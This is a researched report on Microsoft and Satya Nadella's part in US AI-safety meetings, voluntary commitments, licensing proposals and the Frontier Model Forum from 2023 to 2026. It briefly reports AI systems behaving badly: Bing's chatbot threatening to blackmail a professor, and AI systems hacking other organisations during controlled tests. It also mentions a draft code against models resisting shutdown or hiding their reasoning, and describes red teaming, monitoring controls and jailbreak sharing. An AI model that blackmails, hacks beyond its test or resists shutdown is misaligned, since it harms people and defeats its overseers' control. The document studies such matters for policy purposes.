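# Satya Nadella at the 2023 White House and Senate AI meetings

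## The White House meeting of 4 May 2023

Satya Nadella is the chairman of Microsoft and has been its chief executive since 2014. In 2023 he attended the two best-known meetings between US officials and the heads of AI companies, one with Vice President Kamala Harris at the White House on 4 May and the other in the Senate on 13 September. That July, Microsoft made voluntary safety promises to the White House and helped found an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum.

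Microsoft mattered to officials that spring largely because of its stake in OpenAI, which released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022. Microsoft had invested at least $13 billion in OpenAI by May 2023, according to *Microsoft's CEO Responds to Concerns About AI* (Semuels, 2023), a TIME article that draws on an interview with Nadella. In February, Microsoft opened an AI-powered version of its search engine, Bing, to a select group of users. Bing's chatbot embarrassed Microsoft early on by producing a threat to blackmail a philosophy professor. In March, the company introduced Copilot, an assistant inside Word, Excel and Outlook that summarises meetings, drafts emails and analyses data.

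In March some of the biggest names in technology signed an open letter urging AI laboratories to pause training their most powerful systems for six months. In April President Joe Biden said AI could help address disease and climate change but could also harm national security and disrupt the economy. O'Brien and Boak (2023), in *Vice President Kamala Harris is meeting with the chiefs of Google*, also reported the complaint that because OpenAI and some other companies kept their training data secret, outsiders struggled to work out why a chatbot gave biased or false answers, or whether it had drawn on copyrighted work.

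Nadella runs Microsoft, but its president, Brad Smith, leads on public policy and usually spoke for the company on AI regulation in 2023. A Microsoft policy proposal is therefore weak evidence of what Nadella himself argued for.

A frontier model is an AI model that matches or exceeds the most capable models existing at the time. Red teaming means testing a system by having people deliberately try to make it fail or cause harm. Officials drew on two nonbinding documents. The Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which the White House published in October 2022, describes protections people should have when automated systems affect their lives, such as protection from discrimination by algorithms. The AI Risk Management Framework, which the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in January 2023, is a guide to finding and managing the risks of AI systems.

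### The official account

Arati Prabhakar, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, wrote the invitation. She proposed a "frank discussion" of the dangers each side saw in current and upcoming AI, ways to reduce them, and ways to work together, according to Axios' *Top AI CEOs will meet at White House*.

The fullest record of what followed is the readout, a short official summary that the White House published on the day. Four chief executives came: Nadella, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, and Sundar Pichai of Google and its parent company, Alphabet. Ten officials sat across from them. Besides Harris and Prabhakar, they were:

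- Gina Raimondo, the commerce secretary
- Jeff Zients, the president's chief of staff, and a deputy, Bruce Reed
- Mike Donilon, a senior adviser to the president
- Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser
- Susan Rice, the domestic policy adviser
- Lael Brainard, director of the National Economic Council
- Stuart Delery, the White House counsel

This was a senior group of officials for a meeting with four companies, spanning security, economics, law and science. According to the readout, Biden "dropped by" to tell the executives that companies must make sure their products are safe and secure before releasing them.

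Officials asked the executives to model responsible behaviour, put safeguards in place and protect people's rights, in line with the Blueprint and the NIST framework. The discussion then covered three areas: the need for companies to be more transparent about their AI systems with policymakers and the public; the ability to evaluate whether a system is safe, secure and does what its makers intend; and security against malicious actors and attacks.

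The two sides agreed that more work was needed on all of this. The executives' only joint commitment was to continue engaging with the administration. The readout includes no deadline, no test that models must pass and no requirement that companies share information, so a company could have kept the commitment just by staying in contact with officials. Firmer commitments came only in July, when Microsoft and six other companies made them voluntarily.

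The readout attributes no words to Nadella or the other three executives. It is also the host's own summary, and "frank and constructive" could describe either an argument or a friendly conversation. Press coverage does not report the executives' remarks either. Axios wrote before the meeting, as did O'Brien and Boak. Mollman (2023), in *The White House on why Mark Zuckerberg wasn’t invited*, wrote the day after, but quotes administration officials and none of the four executives. Nadella certainly attended, but what he argued for, if anything, is unknown.

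### Who was missing

Mollman wrote about the absence of Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive. Zuckerberg had said "A.I." more than 20 times in his opening remarks on an earnings call the week before, and had described AI as Meta's largest single investment. An administration official told CNN that the meeting was for companies "currently leading in the space", especially in consumer products. Mollman calls the omission glaring, but his article includes some evidence for the official's explanation. Meta's chief technology officer was promising commercial generative AI (systems that produce text, images or code) only by December, and Reuters had obtained an internal memo in which Meta executives discussed the company's late move to AI-friendly hardware.

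The four companies at the meeting formed two pairs of investor and startup. Microsoft was OpenAI's main backer, and Google had invested in Anthropic. The same four companies founded the Frontier Model Forum that July.

Everyone on the list of participants came from the government or the companies, with no independent researcher, civil rights group or union. The administration said in its readout that the meeting was part of a wider effort that also included advocates, researchers, civil rights organisations and others. That is a fair reply to the charge that it never listened to critics, but on 4 May the only people there to challenge what an executive said about his own products were officials who were asking the same companies for more information about them.

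### What the administration announced that day

O'Brien and Boak report that the White House made three announcements alongside the meeting. It would spend $140 million on seven new AI research institutes. The Office of Management and Budget, which oversees how federal agencies operate, would issue guidance within months on the agencies' own use of AI. Leading developers would submit their systems to a public evaluation that August at DEF CON, a hacker convention in Las Vegas.

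The funding was small compared with the companies' spending. It averaged $20 million per institute, and the total was about 1% of what Microsoft alone had put into OpenAI. The guidance for agencies could have a wider effect, since the federal government buys a lot of software and its purchasing rules can shape what vendors build.

The DEF CON exercise affected Microsoft most directly. It was a public form of red teaming, in which people at the convention, rather than a company's own staff, would look for ways to make the systems fail. The four companies at the meeting had agreed to take part, along with the chipmaker Nvidia, the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, and Stability AI, which makes the image generator Stable Diffusion. Heather Frase, then a senior fellow at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told O'Brien and Boak that the event would let skilled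 and creative people test the systems "in one kind of big burst". She also thought a one-time event might be less thorough than a prolonged audit.

Frase's caveat matters because a weekend of testing can reveal weaknesses but cannot establish that a system is safe, and companies keep changing their models afterwards. Still, the exercise had a date, a place and a list of participants, which made it more definite than the undertaking the executives gave in the meeting. The administration, however, described the exercise as an independent commitment by the developers, not as a result of the talks.

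### What Nadella said in public that month

Two interviews come closest to showing Nadella's own view at the time. He gave the first to TIME on 8 May, four days after the meeting. The second, with Andrew Ross Sorkin of the business channel CNBC, aired on 16 May.

Nadella told TIME that companies would be judged only on whether "the benefits far outweigh" the consequences for society, and he expected that they would. He said AI could take over drudgery, let people without a traditional education become software engineers or security analysts, and bring back the economic growth of the early twentieth century, but more evenly spread. He conceded that some people would lose their jobs and that AI systems could learn the biases of the people whose data they are trained on. He rejected calls to stop, which he saw as in some ways calls to give up on growth.

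In the video that accompanies Semuels's article, Nadella separated discussion of the real-world effects of AI already in use from discussion of alignment, which is how to keep any intelligent system under control and in line with human values. He said that both deserved robust debate and that the decisions were ultimately up to regulators and governments. He also said companies should act ahead of the law and expect regulation to follow. He gave the example of synthetic voice technology, where Microsoft had restricted who could use its product even though no law yet required it to.

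Semuels told Nadella that Microsoft had lobbied to keep general-purpose AI, the kind underlying ChatGPT, outside the European Union's planned AI Act. Nadella replied that he was not familiar with what Microsoft might or might not be doing in Europe, and that the company would work within whatever law Europe passed. His answer may simply reflect how he and Smith divided their work, but it meant that he welcomed regulation in general while saying he did not know about his company's efforts to narrow a particular law. He also declined to commit to any limits on military uses of AI.

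He sounded slightly more anxious on CNBC. NBC Philadelphia's *Microsoft CEO Nadella Talks Concerns Around A.I. and Its Impact on Jobs* reports that what scared him most was that the whole of society had to come together to "maximize the opportunity and mitigate the dangers", which he called challenging but necessary. He thought AI was moving fast but in the right direction because people remained "in the loop", which he described as a design choice by Microsoft. The name Copilot expresses the same idea, that a person is in control and the software assists. As an example, he said in the TIME interview that Copilot writes nothing and sends no email until a person has given it something to work from.

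These interviews are good evidence of the position Nadella wanted the public to hear, but they can't show whether he offered, resisted or asked for anything specific in the meeting with Harris. They took place close to the meeting, and his praise in TIME for the way governments and companies were talking to each other is consistent with his having just come from such a conversation. It would be surprising if he had contradicted his public position in front of the vice president. However, the interviews match the agenda of 4 May poorly. He did address evaluation, saying that Microsoft examined where its data came from and tested models for bias, including after release. In neither interview does he discuss the other two topics, which were how much Microsoft should disclose to policymakers and how to protect models from attackers. The setting also differed, since TIME spoke to him as Microsoft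 was promoting Copilot and a survey about overwork that supported the case for buying it.

### Later White House meetings

Nadella returned to the White House to discuss AI under President Donald Trump. On 4 September 2025 he and Microsoft's co-founder, Bill Gates, attended a dinner for technology leaders. Other guests included Altman, Pichai and Zuckerberg. This time the president wanted investment, and he pressed each executive to say how much their company would spend in the United States. GeekWire compared the discussion at times to a high-stakes poker game.

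Unusually, there is a record of what Nadella said. He told Trump that American technology leadership depended on innovation and the world's trust in American products, and praised the administration for creating the conditions for that trust. He called AI education and training for workers "perhaps the most defining issue" and thanked Melania Trump, the first lady, for her attention to it. GeekWire reports no joint agreement from the dinner. Earlier that day, companies had made separate pledges in connection with a meeting of a White House task force on AI education. Microsoft pledged a free year of Microsoft 365 with Copilot for every US college student, wider access for schools, and $1.25 million in prizes for educators. The Copilot offer also serves as marketing. GeekWire's account of Nadella's remarks includes nothing about the dangers he had discussed in May 2023.

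A year later, safety was under discussion again. By September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had admitted that their AI systems had hacked into other organisations during supposedly controlled tests. Amodei had called on leading firms to slow down, while Zuckerberg and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, played down the danger, according to *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as he gathers with tech executives* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026). On 29 September, Trump and House Speaker Mike Johnson hosted a lunch for industry leaders and officials. *Full list of attendees at White House AI lunch* (Isenstadt and Curi, 2026) lists 31 confirmed guests, including Nadella.

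The resulting one-page text, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, came from the industry. *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) traced the idea to a conversation between Zuckerberg and Johnson at a state dinner the week before. Zuckerberg then circulated a draft before the lunch, according to *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026). Zuckerberg, whom the Biden White House had left off its list in 2023, therefore wrote the first version of the 2026 agreement.

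The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump, tech moguls, release AI deal following White House luncheon* describes four layers of control that the accord asks of each company:

- internal controls that monitor what models can do, and whether they behave as intended, during training and use, covering areas such as cybersecurity and biosecurity
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an outside auditor or evaluator that makes its own assessment
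- an independent committee of the company's board that receives the reports

The accord is far more specific than a promise to keep engaging, but it has no more legal force. Johnson described the commitments as voluntary and Trump called them "morally binding" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). The accord sets no penalties or timetable, though it states that turning the steps into law may make sense over time. Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, argued that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the harm, according to NPR's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Elon Musk, who signed for xAI, said the executives had essentially agreed to grade each other's homework.

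Besides Musk and Trump, the signatories were Amodei, Pichai, Zuckerberg, Huang and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. Microsoft was the only one of the four companies at the 2023 meeting that did not sign. Amazon did not sign either, although Nadella and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, were both at the lunch. New Vision's *What's in Trump's AI deal and who has reacted?* (2026) notes that Microsoft builds its own models and holds stakes in both OpenAI and Anthropic, but gives no reason for its absence. The missing signature is not good evidence that Microsoft rejected the terms. NPR points out that the signatories were already taking some of these steps or had promised them before, so signing may not have committed a company to much.

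Nadella's view of the accord is as hard to establish as his part in the 2023 meeting. Trump took questions on the White House driveway for about half an hour with the chief executives lined up behind him. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reports that Trump called Zuckerberg forward to speak, and NPR quotes Amodei on the "very real risks" of the technology. Neither outlet quotes Nadella, nor do Scribner and colleagues.

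## Microsoft's voluntary commitments of July 2023

On 21 July 2023, eleven weeks after the meeting with Harris, the White House announced that seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) had agreed to the same eight commitments. It published them as *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023).

Microsoft also set out fourteen commitments of its own in *Voluntary Commitments by Microsoft to Advance Responsible AI Innovation* (Microsoft, 2023), a paper dated 19 July. Several go well beyond the common text. Microsoft shared one of them, to join a forum on evaluation standards, with Google, Anthropic and OpenAI.

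### The common text

The eight commitments cover safety, security and public trust. On safety, the companies promised to have their own staff and outsiders red-team their models for dangers such as help with biological weapons, hacking, and a model's ability to copy itself. They also promised to share information about risks with one another and governments. On security, they promised to protect unreleased model weights (the numbers a model learns in training, which are enough to run a copy of it) and to reward outsiders who report flaws. The four commitments on trust are to mark AI-generated audio and images, publish what each model can and cannot do, research risks to society such as bias, and use AI to address problems like climate change and cancer.

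The commitments applied only to generative models more powerful overall than GPT-4, Claude 2 and any other model then released. The companies intended to keep them until regulations on the same issues took effect. Eight more companies joined in September 2023, as the White House announced in *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), and Apple followed in July 2024. The September version covered new models more powerful than the company's own best existing model, so it also applied to companies that trailed the leaders.

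Smith, not Nadella, represented Microsoft at the White House on 21 July, according to FedScoop's *OpenAI, Meta and other tech firms sign onto White House AI commitments*. Google, Meta and OpenAI also sent someone other than their chief executive. Amodei came in person, as did Mustafa Suleyman, who ran Inflection at the time and joined Microsoft the following year.

Smith also spoke publicly for Microsoft, writing in a blog post that the commitments would help "ensure the promise of AI stays ahead of its risks", as GeekWire reported. FedScoop and *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* (O'Brien and Miller, 2023) also quote him. None of the three articles includes a comment from Nadella. As chief executive, he was responsible for what Microsoft promised, but the coverage does not indicate what he thought of the commitments or whether he shaped them.

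### Microsoft's fourteen points

The fourteen points include existing practices, new undertakings and political positions. The labels in the table are approximate because several points contain some of each.

| Point | What Microsoft promised | Kind of promise |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Keep testing AI systems before and after release, with independent red teaming of high-risk ones | Mostly existing practice |
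| 2 | Join other leading developers in a forum on evaluation standards | New |
| 3 | Mark AI-generated images with their origin | New, though announced in May |
| 4 | Follow the NIST framework and attest to this in customer contracts | Mostly existing practice |
| 5 | Build safety into high-risk models and applications | New |
| 6 | Find and reduce cybersecurity risks in its AI products | Mostly existing practice |
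| 7 | Exchange information about threats to highly capable models | New |
| 8 | Support a licensing regime for highly capable models | Support for a law |
| 9 | Support know-your-customer rules for AI services | Support for a law |
| 10 | Tell people when they are dealing with AI, and document what it can do | Mostly existing practice |
| 11 | Give academic researchers more access to models | Mostly existing practice |
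| 12 | Explore joining a pilot for a national AI research resource | New |
| 13 | Publish an annual transparency report | New |
| 14 | Support a public national registry of high-risk AI systems | Support for a law |

By this count, five points mainly extended what Microsoft already did, six were new and three were promises to support legislation. Microsoft could keep those three promises by speaking in favour of a law, whether or not Congress passed one.

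The most demanding promises concerned "highly capable" models, Microsoft's phrase for the few that are very advanced or redefine the frontier. If Microsoft trained such a model itself, at least one outside expert would red-team it before release, including for dangerous capabilities. Microsoft would then share a summary of the results with "key stakeholders", whom it did not name. For high-risk applications, the testers only had to be independent of the product team, so they could be Microsoft employees.

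Microsoft also promised to write a safety plan for the training of any highly capable model before the training began. This is a useful stage to intervene because once a model is finished, its developer has already paid for it and has a strong reason to release it even if it fails a test. However, Microsoft did not commit to publishing the plan or showing it to anyone outside the company.

"Safety brakes" would apply to any system Microsoft built that used a highly capable model to control critical infrastructure, such as a power grid. The system would have to detect and avoid unintended consequences, and be able to disengage or switch off if it behaved in unintended ways. Microsoft said the design would vary from system to system. Detection is the hard part because a brake that relies on the system to detect its own errors can fail along with the system. Under its licensing proposal, Microsoft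 wanted the data center operator to be able to step in as a separate layer of protection.

The promise on content provenance was the easiest to check. Microsoft said that its image tools, Designer and Bing Image Creator, would automatically attach signed data to each picture to show that AI had made it. It expected to finish the engineering by the end of 2023. The tools would follow a specification from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a standards body that Microsoft co-founded. Anyone with suitable software can check the signature and learn where a picture came from. A missing signature does not prove that a picture was made without AI, because a screenshot does not copy the signed data.

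Microsoft's commitments were much lighter for OpenAI's models, which it sold through its Azure cloud service, than for models it trained itself. For OpenAI's models, it would refer customers to OpenAI's red-teaming results and rely on OpenAI's documentation. For its own, Microsoft would arrange the outside testing and document capabilities, limitations, intended uses and a summary of test results. It is reasonable for the company that trains a model to document it. But in 2023 Bing's chatbot and Copilot both ran on OpenAI's models, so the strictest promises in the paper applied to models that Microsoft, in its own words, "may train itself in the future".

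### How the licensing regime would work

Microsoft wanted a new regulator to license both the developers of highly capable models and the data centers where they train and run them. The regulator could set the threshold for a highly capable model by the computing power used in training or by what the model can do. Microsoft thought a threshold based on capability would last longer. It would also be harder to apply before a model is trained, because nobody could yet measure its abilities.

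The developer would notify the regulator before starting a large training run. It would also have to carry out a comprehensive risk assessment, looking for dangerous or breakthrough capabilities.

The training would take place in a licensed data center. To get a license, the operator would need adequate cybersecurity, physical security and safety architecture, and possibly a way to comply with export controls. The operator, developer and regulator would share information about threats, and the operator would also act as a check on the developer. Microsoft suggested that a regulator might receive reports of any computing use that looked like a large training run, so it could still find a company that skipped the advance notice.

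Internal and external experts would test the model at several checkpoints before release. How freely the developer could release it would depend on the risk the experts found and on how well users, regulators and others could manage the remaining risk.

Know-your-customer checks would apply when people wanted to use the model for something sensitive. Banks already have to verify their customers' identities, assess their risk and watch their transactions for suspicious activity. Microsoft proposed a version for AI called KY3C, in which companies would know their cloud, their customers and their content. The company that dealt directly with the user would check the customer, whether it was the model's developer, an application maker or the cloud provider. Microsoft admitted that it had not worked out who should collect and keep the data in each case. Monitoring would continue after release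 to confirm that the safeguards worked and that people remained in control.

In the paper, Microsoft did not propose a level of risk at which the regulator should refuse permission to train a model, or a penalty for a company that trained one without permission. Both would determine how strict such a regime was.

Microsoft also had a commercial interest in licensing. It would have needed licences as both a developer and a data center operator, but it could afford them more easily than most companies. O'Brien and Miller reported that some experts and smaller competitors worried this kind of regulation would favour OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, because compliance costs would push out others. The threshold partly addresses this worry, since a startup with modest models would need no licence, but one trying to catch up with the leaders would still face the full cost. Senators took up the dispute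 over licensing that September.

### Objections at the time

Critics mostly accepted the content of the common text but objected that nobody could enforce it. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group, pointed out in *White House Announces New, Voluntary Commitments from Leading AI Companies* (2023) that the administration had given no method for holding the companies to account. O'Brien and Miller found no detail on who would audit the technology. James Steyer, founder of the nonprofit Common Sense Media, told them that many technology companies had failed to "walk the walk" on earlier voluntary pledges.

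Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, was more positive. In the center's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), he called the commitments "a valuable first step" but said they had to lead to binding regulation. The White House did not really disagree, since it presented the commitments as a way to act while it prepared an executive order and sought legislation.

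Another complaint was that the companies were promising to do what they already did. A White House official told reporters that the commitments would change the status quo in some cases, though FedScoop's report of the call gives no examples. Microsoft's paper has evidence for both views. Microsoft wrote that it had already developed its own red-teaming methods, that its internal standard was closely aligned with the NIST framework, and that it had announced the image marking in May. Outside testing of its most capable models and a safety plan before training were real additions, but they were in Microsoft's own paper, and the official was talking about the text common to all the companies.

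### Whether Microsoft kept its promises

The most thorough check on the common text is Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*. They split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators drawn from the text's wording, and scored all 16 signatories on what the companies themselves had published by the end of 2024. They found documents by hand and with an AI search service, and two of them independently scored every indicator. The two agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, or about 76%, and the whole team settled the rest. That is a lot of disagreement for yes-or-no questions, and Wang and colleagues attribute much of it to vague wording. For instance, it's hard to say what would count as failing to "advance privacy".

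Microsoft scored 73.3%, or 22 of the 30 points. That put it fourth, behind OpenAI (83.3%), Anthropic (80.0%) and Google (76.7%), and ahead of Amazon and Meta (both 66.7%). The average was 53.3%, and Apple came last with 13.3%.

Microsoft's best scores were for provenance and for rewarding reports of flaws, where it received full points. Wang and colleagues credited it with attaching origin data to AI-generated content, watermarking synthetic speech and offering a tool that checks the marks. The provenance score is more meaningful for Microsoft than for some other companies, because those whose main models produced no audio or images got the points automatically. The score shows that the marking existed by the end of 2024, but not that Microsoft met its own deadline a year earlier.

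Microsoft scored 33% on red teaming, while OpenAI and Anthropic each scored 100%. It had an internal red team, but Wang and colleagues could not establish whether outside experts had tested its models. They also found that Microsoft's published testing framework did not cover the risk of a model acting autonomously or copying itself. This is the weakest part of Microsoft's record, since outside testing was one of the strongest promises in its own paper.

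Microsoft also missed the other six points. Wang and colleagues found no evidence that it shared non-public information about its own models with the government, had a programme for detecting insider threats to them, or had given its trust and safety team real authority. Its reporting on Phi-4, which they treated as its flagship model, included no safety results for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risks and no discussion of risks to society. No company earned the last point, which was for helping citizens understand AI.

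A zero in this study means that Wang and colleagues found no adequate public evidence, not necessarily that the company broke its promise. Only the commitment on public reporting required companies to publish anything, and a company may have good reasons not to disclose how it protects its model weights. Wang and colleagues also awarded some points generously. Microsoft received three for belonging to the Frontier Model Forum or a government-run consortium, without evidence of what it had told the other members.

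Microsoft could also argue that Phi-4 was a small model, well short of the frontier in December 2024. The July text covered only models beyond the 2023 frontier, and Microsoft had promised outside red teaming only for highly capable models, so it could have skipped outside tests of Phi-4 without breaking either promise. This defence is fair for Phi-4, but it also means that the strongest promises required little of Microsoft while its most powerful products ran on OpenAI's models.

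Microsoft's record on documentation is better. It published Phi-4's capabilities, limitations, intended uses and red-teaming results, which is most of what it had promised for models it trained. It also published its first Responsible AI Transparency Report in May 2024 and another in June 2025. These are Microsoft's accounts of its own work. In 2023 it had promised only to describe how its governance systems functioned, with case studies, which it could do every year without disclosing any failed tests.

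In February 2025 Microsoft added a Frontier Governance Framework, which followed from a pledge it and 15 other companies had made at an AI summit in Seoul the year before. It covers three dangers: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; offensive cyber operations; and advanced autonomy. The framework is a better guide than the 2023 paper to what Microsoft means by a dangerous capability, though the company wrote it and applies it itself. In August 2025 Microsoft released the first of its larger in-house models, known as MAI. Wang and colleagues used evidence that ends too early to show whether outside experts tested any of these models.

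### After the executive order

For a little over a year, federal rules backed up part of what the companies had promised. The executive order on AI that Biden signed on 30 October 2023 required developers to tell the government when they were training a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and to share the results of their red teaming. It also directed the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained large models that could help with cyberattacks. Both measures resemble parts of Microsoft's licensing proposal, but developers did not need permission to go ahead.

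Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The commitments did not depend on it, and Wang and colleagues note that nobody undid them. By their own terms, they should last until regulation replaces them. That had not happened at the federal level by the end of September 2026, when Congress was at an impasse and Trump still opposed legislation, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. The commitments therefore still stand, but the administration that collected them never set up a way to check them.

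Microsoft's latest promises are also self-imposed. In September 2026 it published a draft code of conduct that would bar its in-house models from resisting shutdown or hiding their reasoning (Bishop, 2026, *Microsoft floats rules for its AI models as industry weighs slowdown*). The 37-page draft would guide model development from 2027 (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*). The "safety brakes" of 2023 covered only systems that controlled critical infrastructure. The draft extends the same concern to the general behavior of Microsoft's models.

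This time Nadella made the announcement himself, in a post on X. He wrote that AI was not worth pursuing unless it could help people and stay under human control, according to 龙 in the Chinese-language news article *纳德拉呼吁AI治理去中心化*. He welcomed a deliberate pace of development to allow time for alignment research. He also welcomed "embedded evaluators", outside testers who would work within AI companies. Amodei had just proposed giving such testers the same access as employees. Anthropic committed to doing so and Altman said OpenAI would follow, but the article reports no such commitment from Nadella.

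## The founding of the Frontier Model Forum

In the second of its fourteen points, Microsoft promised jointly with Alphabet, Anthropic and OpenAI to work with the White House and other federal agencies to "identify or establish a focused forum" on AI safety. The forum would recommend standards for evaluating new safety and security problems and for reducing large-scale risks. Microsoft wrote that the standards would be "clear, definite, and capable of being evaluated independently by third parties". The companies would update the White House on their progress at the end of 2023.

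On 26 July 2023, a week after the date on Microsoft's paper, the same four companies announced the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for the safe development of frontier models.

### The link to the July pledge

It is reasonable to infer that the Forum was meant to fulfil the pledge, although the founders' joint announcement (Anthropic, 2023) does not mention it. The founders and the timing match, and one of the Forum's aims was to enable "independent, standardized evaluations". The four companies had also approached the government together before, to request a cybersecurity meeting that the White House hosted after the May meeting with Harris.

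The Forum matches the common text even more closely. The September version, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), describes a "forum or mechanism" through which companies could share information about threats and set up technical working groups. The Forum went on to do both. However, *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, by the research organisation GovAI, notes that three of the seven July signatories (Amazon, Meta and Inflection) were not in the Forum.

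The Forum differed from what the companies had promised mainly in the government's role. They had promised to find or create a forum together with federal agencies, but they announced one themselves and planned to consult governments about its design in the following weeks. The Forum gained a formal link to government standards work only in February 2024, when it joined a NIST consortium set up to develop ways of measuring AI safety, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Joins USAISI Consortium as a Founding Member*.

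There is no public sign of the promised end-of-year update. The closest document is the Frontier Model Forum's *Year in Review* (2023), a short blog post published on 21 December by its executive director, Chris Meserole. He wrote that the four companies were setting up workstreams to develop shared practices and standards, but he recommended no standard and mentioned no report to the White House. The companies had not promised to publish the update, so they may have sent it privately.

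### What the founders announced

The founders defined frontier models as large-scale machine-learning models that exceed the capabilities of the most advanced existing models and can perform a wide variety of tasks. Read literally, this covers only a model that sets a new record, so a company's model would stop qualifying as soon as a rival's overtook it. The Frontier Model Forum later adopted a looser definition. The 2024 version of its *Our mission* defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model that outperforms all other models that have been widely available for at least 12 months, based on ordinary benchmarks or tests of high-risk capabilities. This definition intentionally allows models from several companies to qualify at once.

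The Forum started with four aims:

- to advance safety research
- to identify best practices
- to share knowledge with policymakers, academics, civil society and other companies
- to support uses of AI against problems such as climate change, cancer and cyber threats

The last aim no longer appears among the Frontier Model Forum's mandates. The Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) lists three, all about safety and security.

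To join the Frontier Model Forum, a company had to develop and deploy frontier models, show a strong commitment to safety and be willing to contribute to the Forum's work. By 2024 the Forum had made the last two conditions more specific. Applicants had to show that their safety reviews could delay or suspend a release, support outside evaluations and commit to at least three years of funding. The Forum also loosened the first condition, and a company now needs the ability to develop frontier models "or deploy at scale". That wording fits Microsoft better than the original did, because Microsoft relies on OpenAI's models.

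The founders also promised to set up, within months, an advisory board with "a diversity of backgrounds and perspectives". In December 2023 Meserole still expected to announce it in the new year. The Forum's news list includes no announcement of it, and the only board in its annual report is an operating board of six people, all employed by member companies. Outsiders take part in some of the Forum's expert working groups, but there is no sign that they gained a formal role in running the Forum.

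Smith spoke for Microsoft in the announcement. He said AI companies had a responsibility to ensure that their technology "is safe, secure, and remains under human control", and called the Forum a vital step. Policy executives also spoke for Google and OpenAI, and Amodei was the only chief executive to comment. Nadella is not known to have commented publicly on the Forum, at its launch or since. Natasha Crampton, Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer, sits on the board and has spoken for the company about the Forum's work.

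### Members, money and publications

The Forum announced Meserole's appointment in October 2023. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024, bringing the membership to six. The December 2025 annual report lists the same six companies.

The Frontier Model Forum is a small organisation funded by members' fees. Its operating revenue was $2 million in the 2024 financial year and $3 million in 2025, the latter equal to about $500,000 per member company. The annual report gives no staff numbers, but that budget could not pay for a large technical team.

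A separate AI Safety Fund pays for outside research. The Forum announced it in late 2023 with an initial $10 million, and it grew to $12 million. The money came from the four founding companies and from philanthropic donors, including Schmidt Sciences and the Estonian investor Jaan Tallinn. The fund gave $4 million to 12 recipients in its first round and more than $5.2 million to 11 in its second, in November 2025. The Forum does not say how much Microsoft contributed.

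One grant supported the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of 322 questions that measures how well a model can help someone troubleshoot virus experiments. The nonprofit SecureBio developed it, and the dataset is open to company safety teams, regulators and academics. This is useful evidence in the Forum's favour, because regulators can run the same test as the companies. But the fund has become less independent. The Meridian Institute, an outside organisation, managed it until announcing in June 2025 that the institute was winding down. The Forum, which AI developers control, then took over and now awards the grants for research into the dangers of those developers' products.

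By 10 September 2026, the Frontier Model Forum's *Publications* page listed 18 issue briefs and five technical reports. Many concern frontier AI frameworks, such as Microsoft's Frontier Governance Framework, in which developers explain how they will manage the most severe risks. The technical reports explain how to assess dangerous capabilities, set thresholds, choose safeguards, use outside assessors and manage cyber risks.

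A May 2025 brief describes an emerging industry consensus on when a model's knowledge of biology may call for further tests or stronger safeguards. A March 2025 brief proposes publishing some results of biological safety tests, sharing others only with trusted experts and keeping the rest within the company. These publications are guidance, and the Forum has announced no penalty for members that ignore them. Eight of the 18 briefs have "preliminary", "emerging" or "early" in their titles. The four companies had promised "clear" and "definite" standards, though such caution makes sense in a young field.

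### Sharing threats and vulnerabilities

In March 2025, twenty months after the launch, all the members signed a voluntary agreement to share sensitive information about frontier AI. It covers:

- **Vulnerabilities:** flaws that weaken a model's safety or security, such as jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting past a model's safeguards
- **Threats:** attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model or manipulate it, including who may be behind them and how they operate
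- **Capabilities of concern:** abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as help with biological weapons, offensive hacking or acting autonomously

If Microsoft discovers a new jailbreak, the same technique may work on other companies' models. A warning would let those companies fix the problem before attackers find it, but publishing the details would also tell the attackers. Microsoft can instead send the details to the other members through the Forum's confidential channel. The Forum provides legal and technical arrangements to protect trade secrets and keep the exchange within antitrust law, which restricts coordination between competitors.

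Members have used the channel to share vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and safety protocols, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* (2026). The Forum has also drawn on the agreement to develop guidance and test datasets for biology and cybersecurity prompts that could serve either legitimate or harmful purposes. The update includes no figures and does not identify which company shared what. Microsoft's visible contributions are its fees, its share of the safety fund, its signature on the agreement and Crampton's work on the board. It is not publicly known how many jailbreaks the company has shared. There are good reasons to keep the details secret, but a yearly total for each company seems unlikely to help an attacker.

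The agreement also only partly fulfils Microsoft's seventh point, a commitment to join a "multistakeholder" exchange of threat information. Microsoft had written that safe development would require the private and public sectors to exchange such information. The Forum's founders also promised mechanisms that would include governments. In February 2026 the Forum was still planning to set up channels with governments "as needed", and intended to try sharing with other AI companies first.

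### The incidents of 2026

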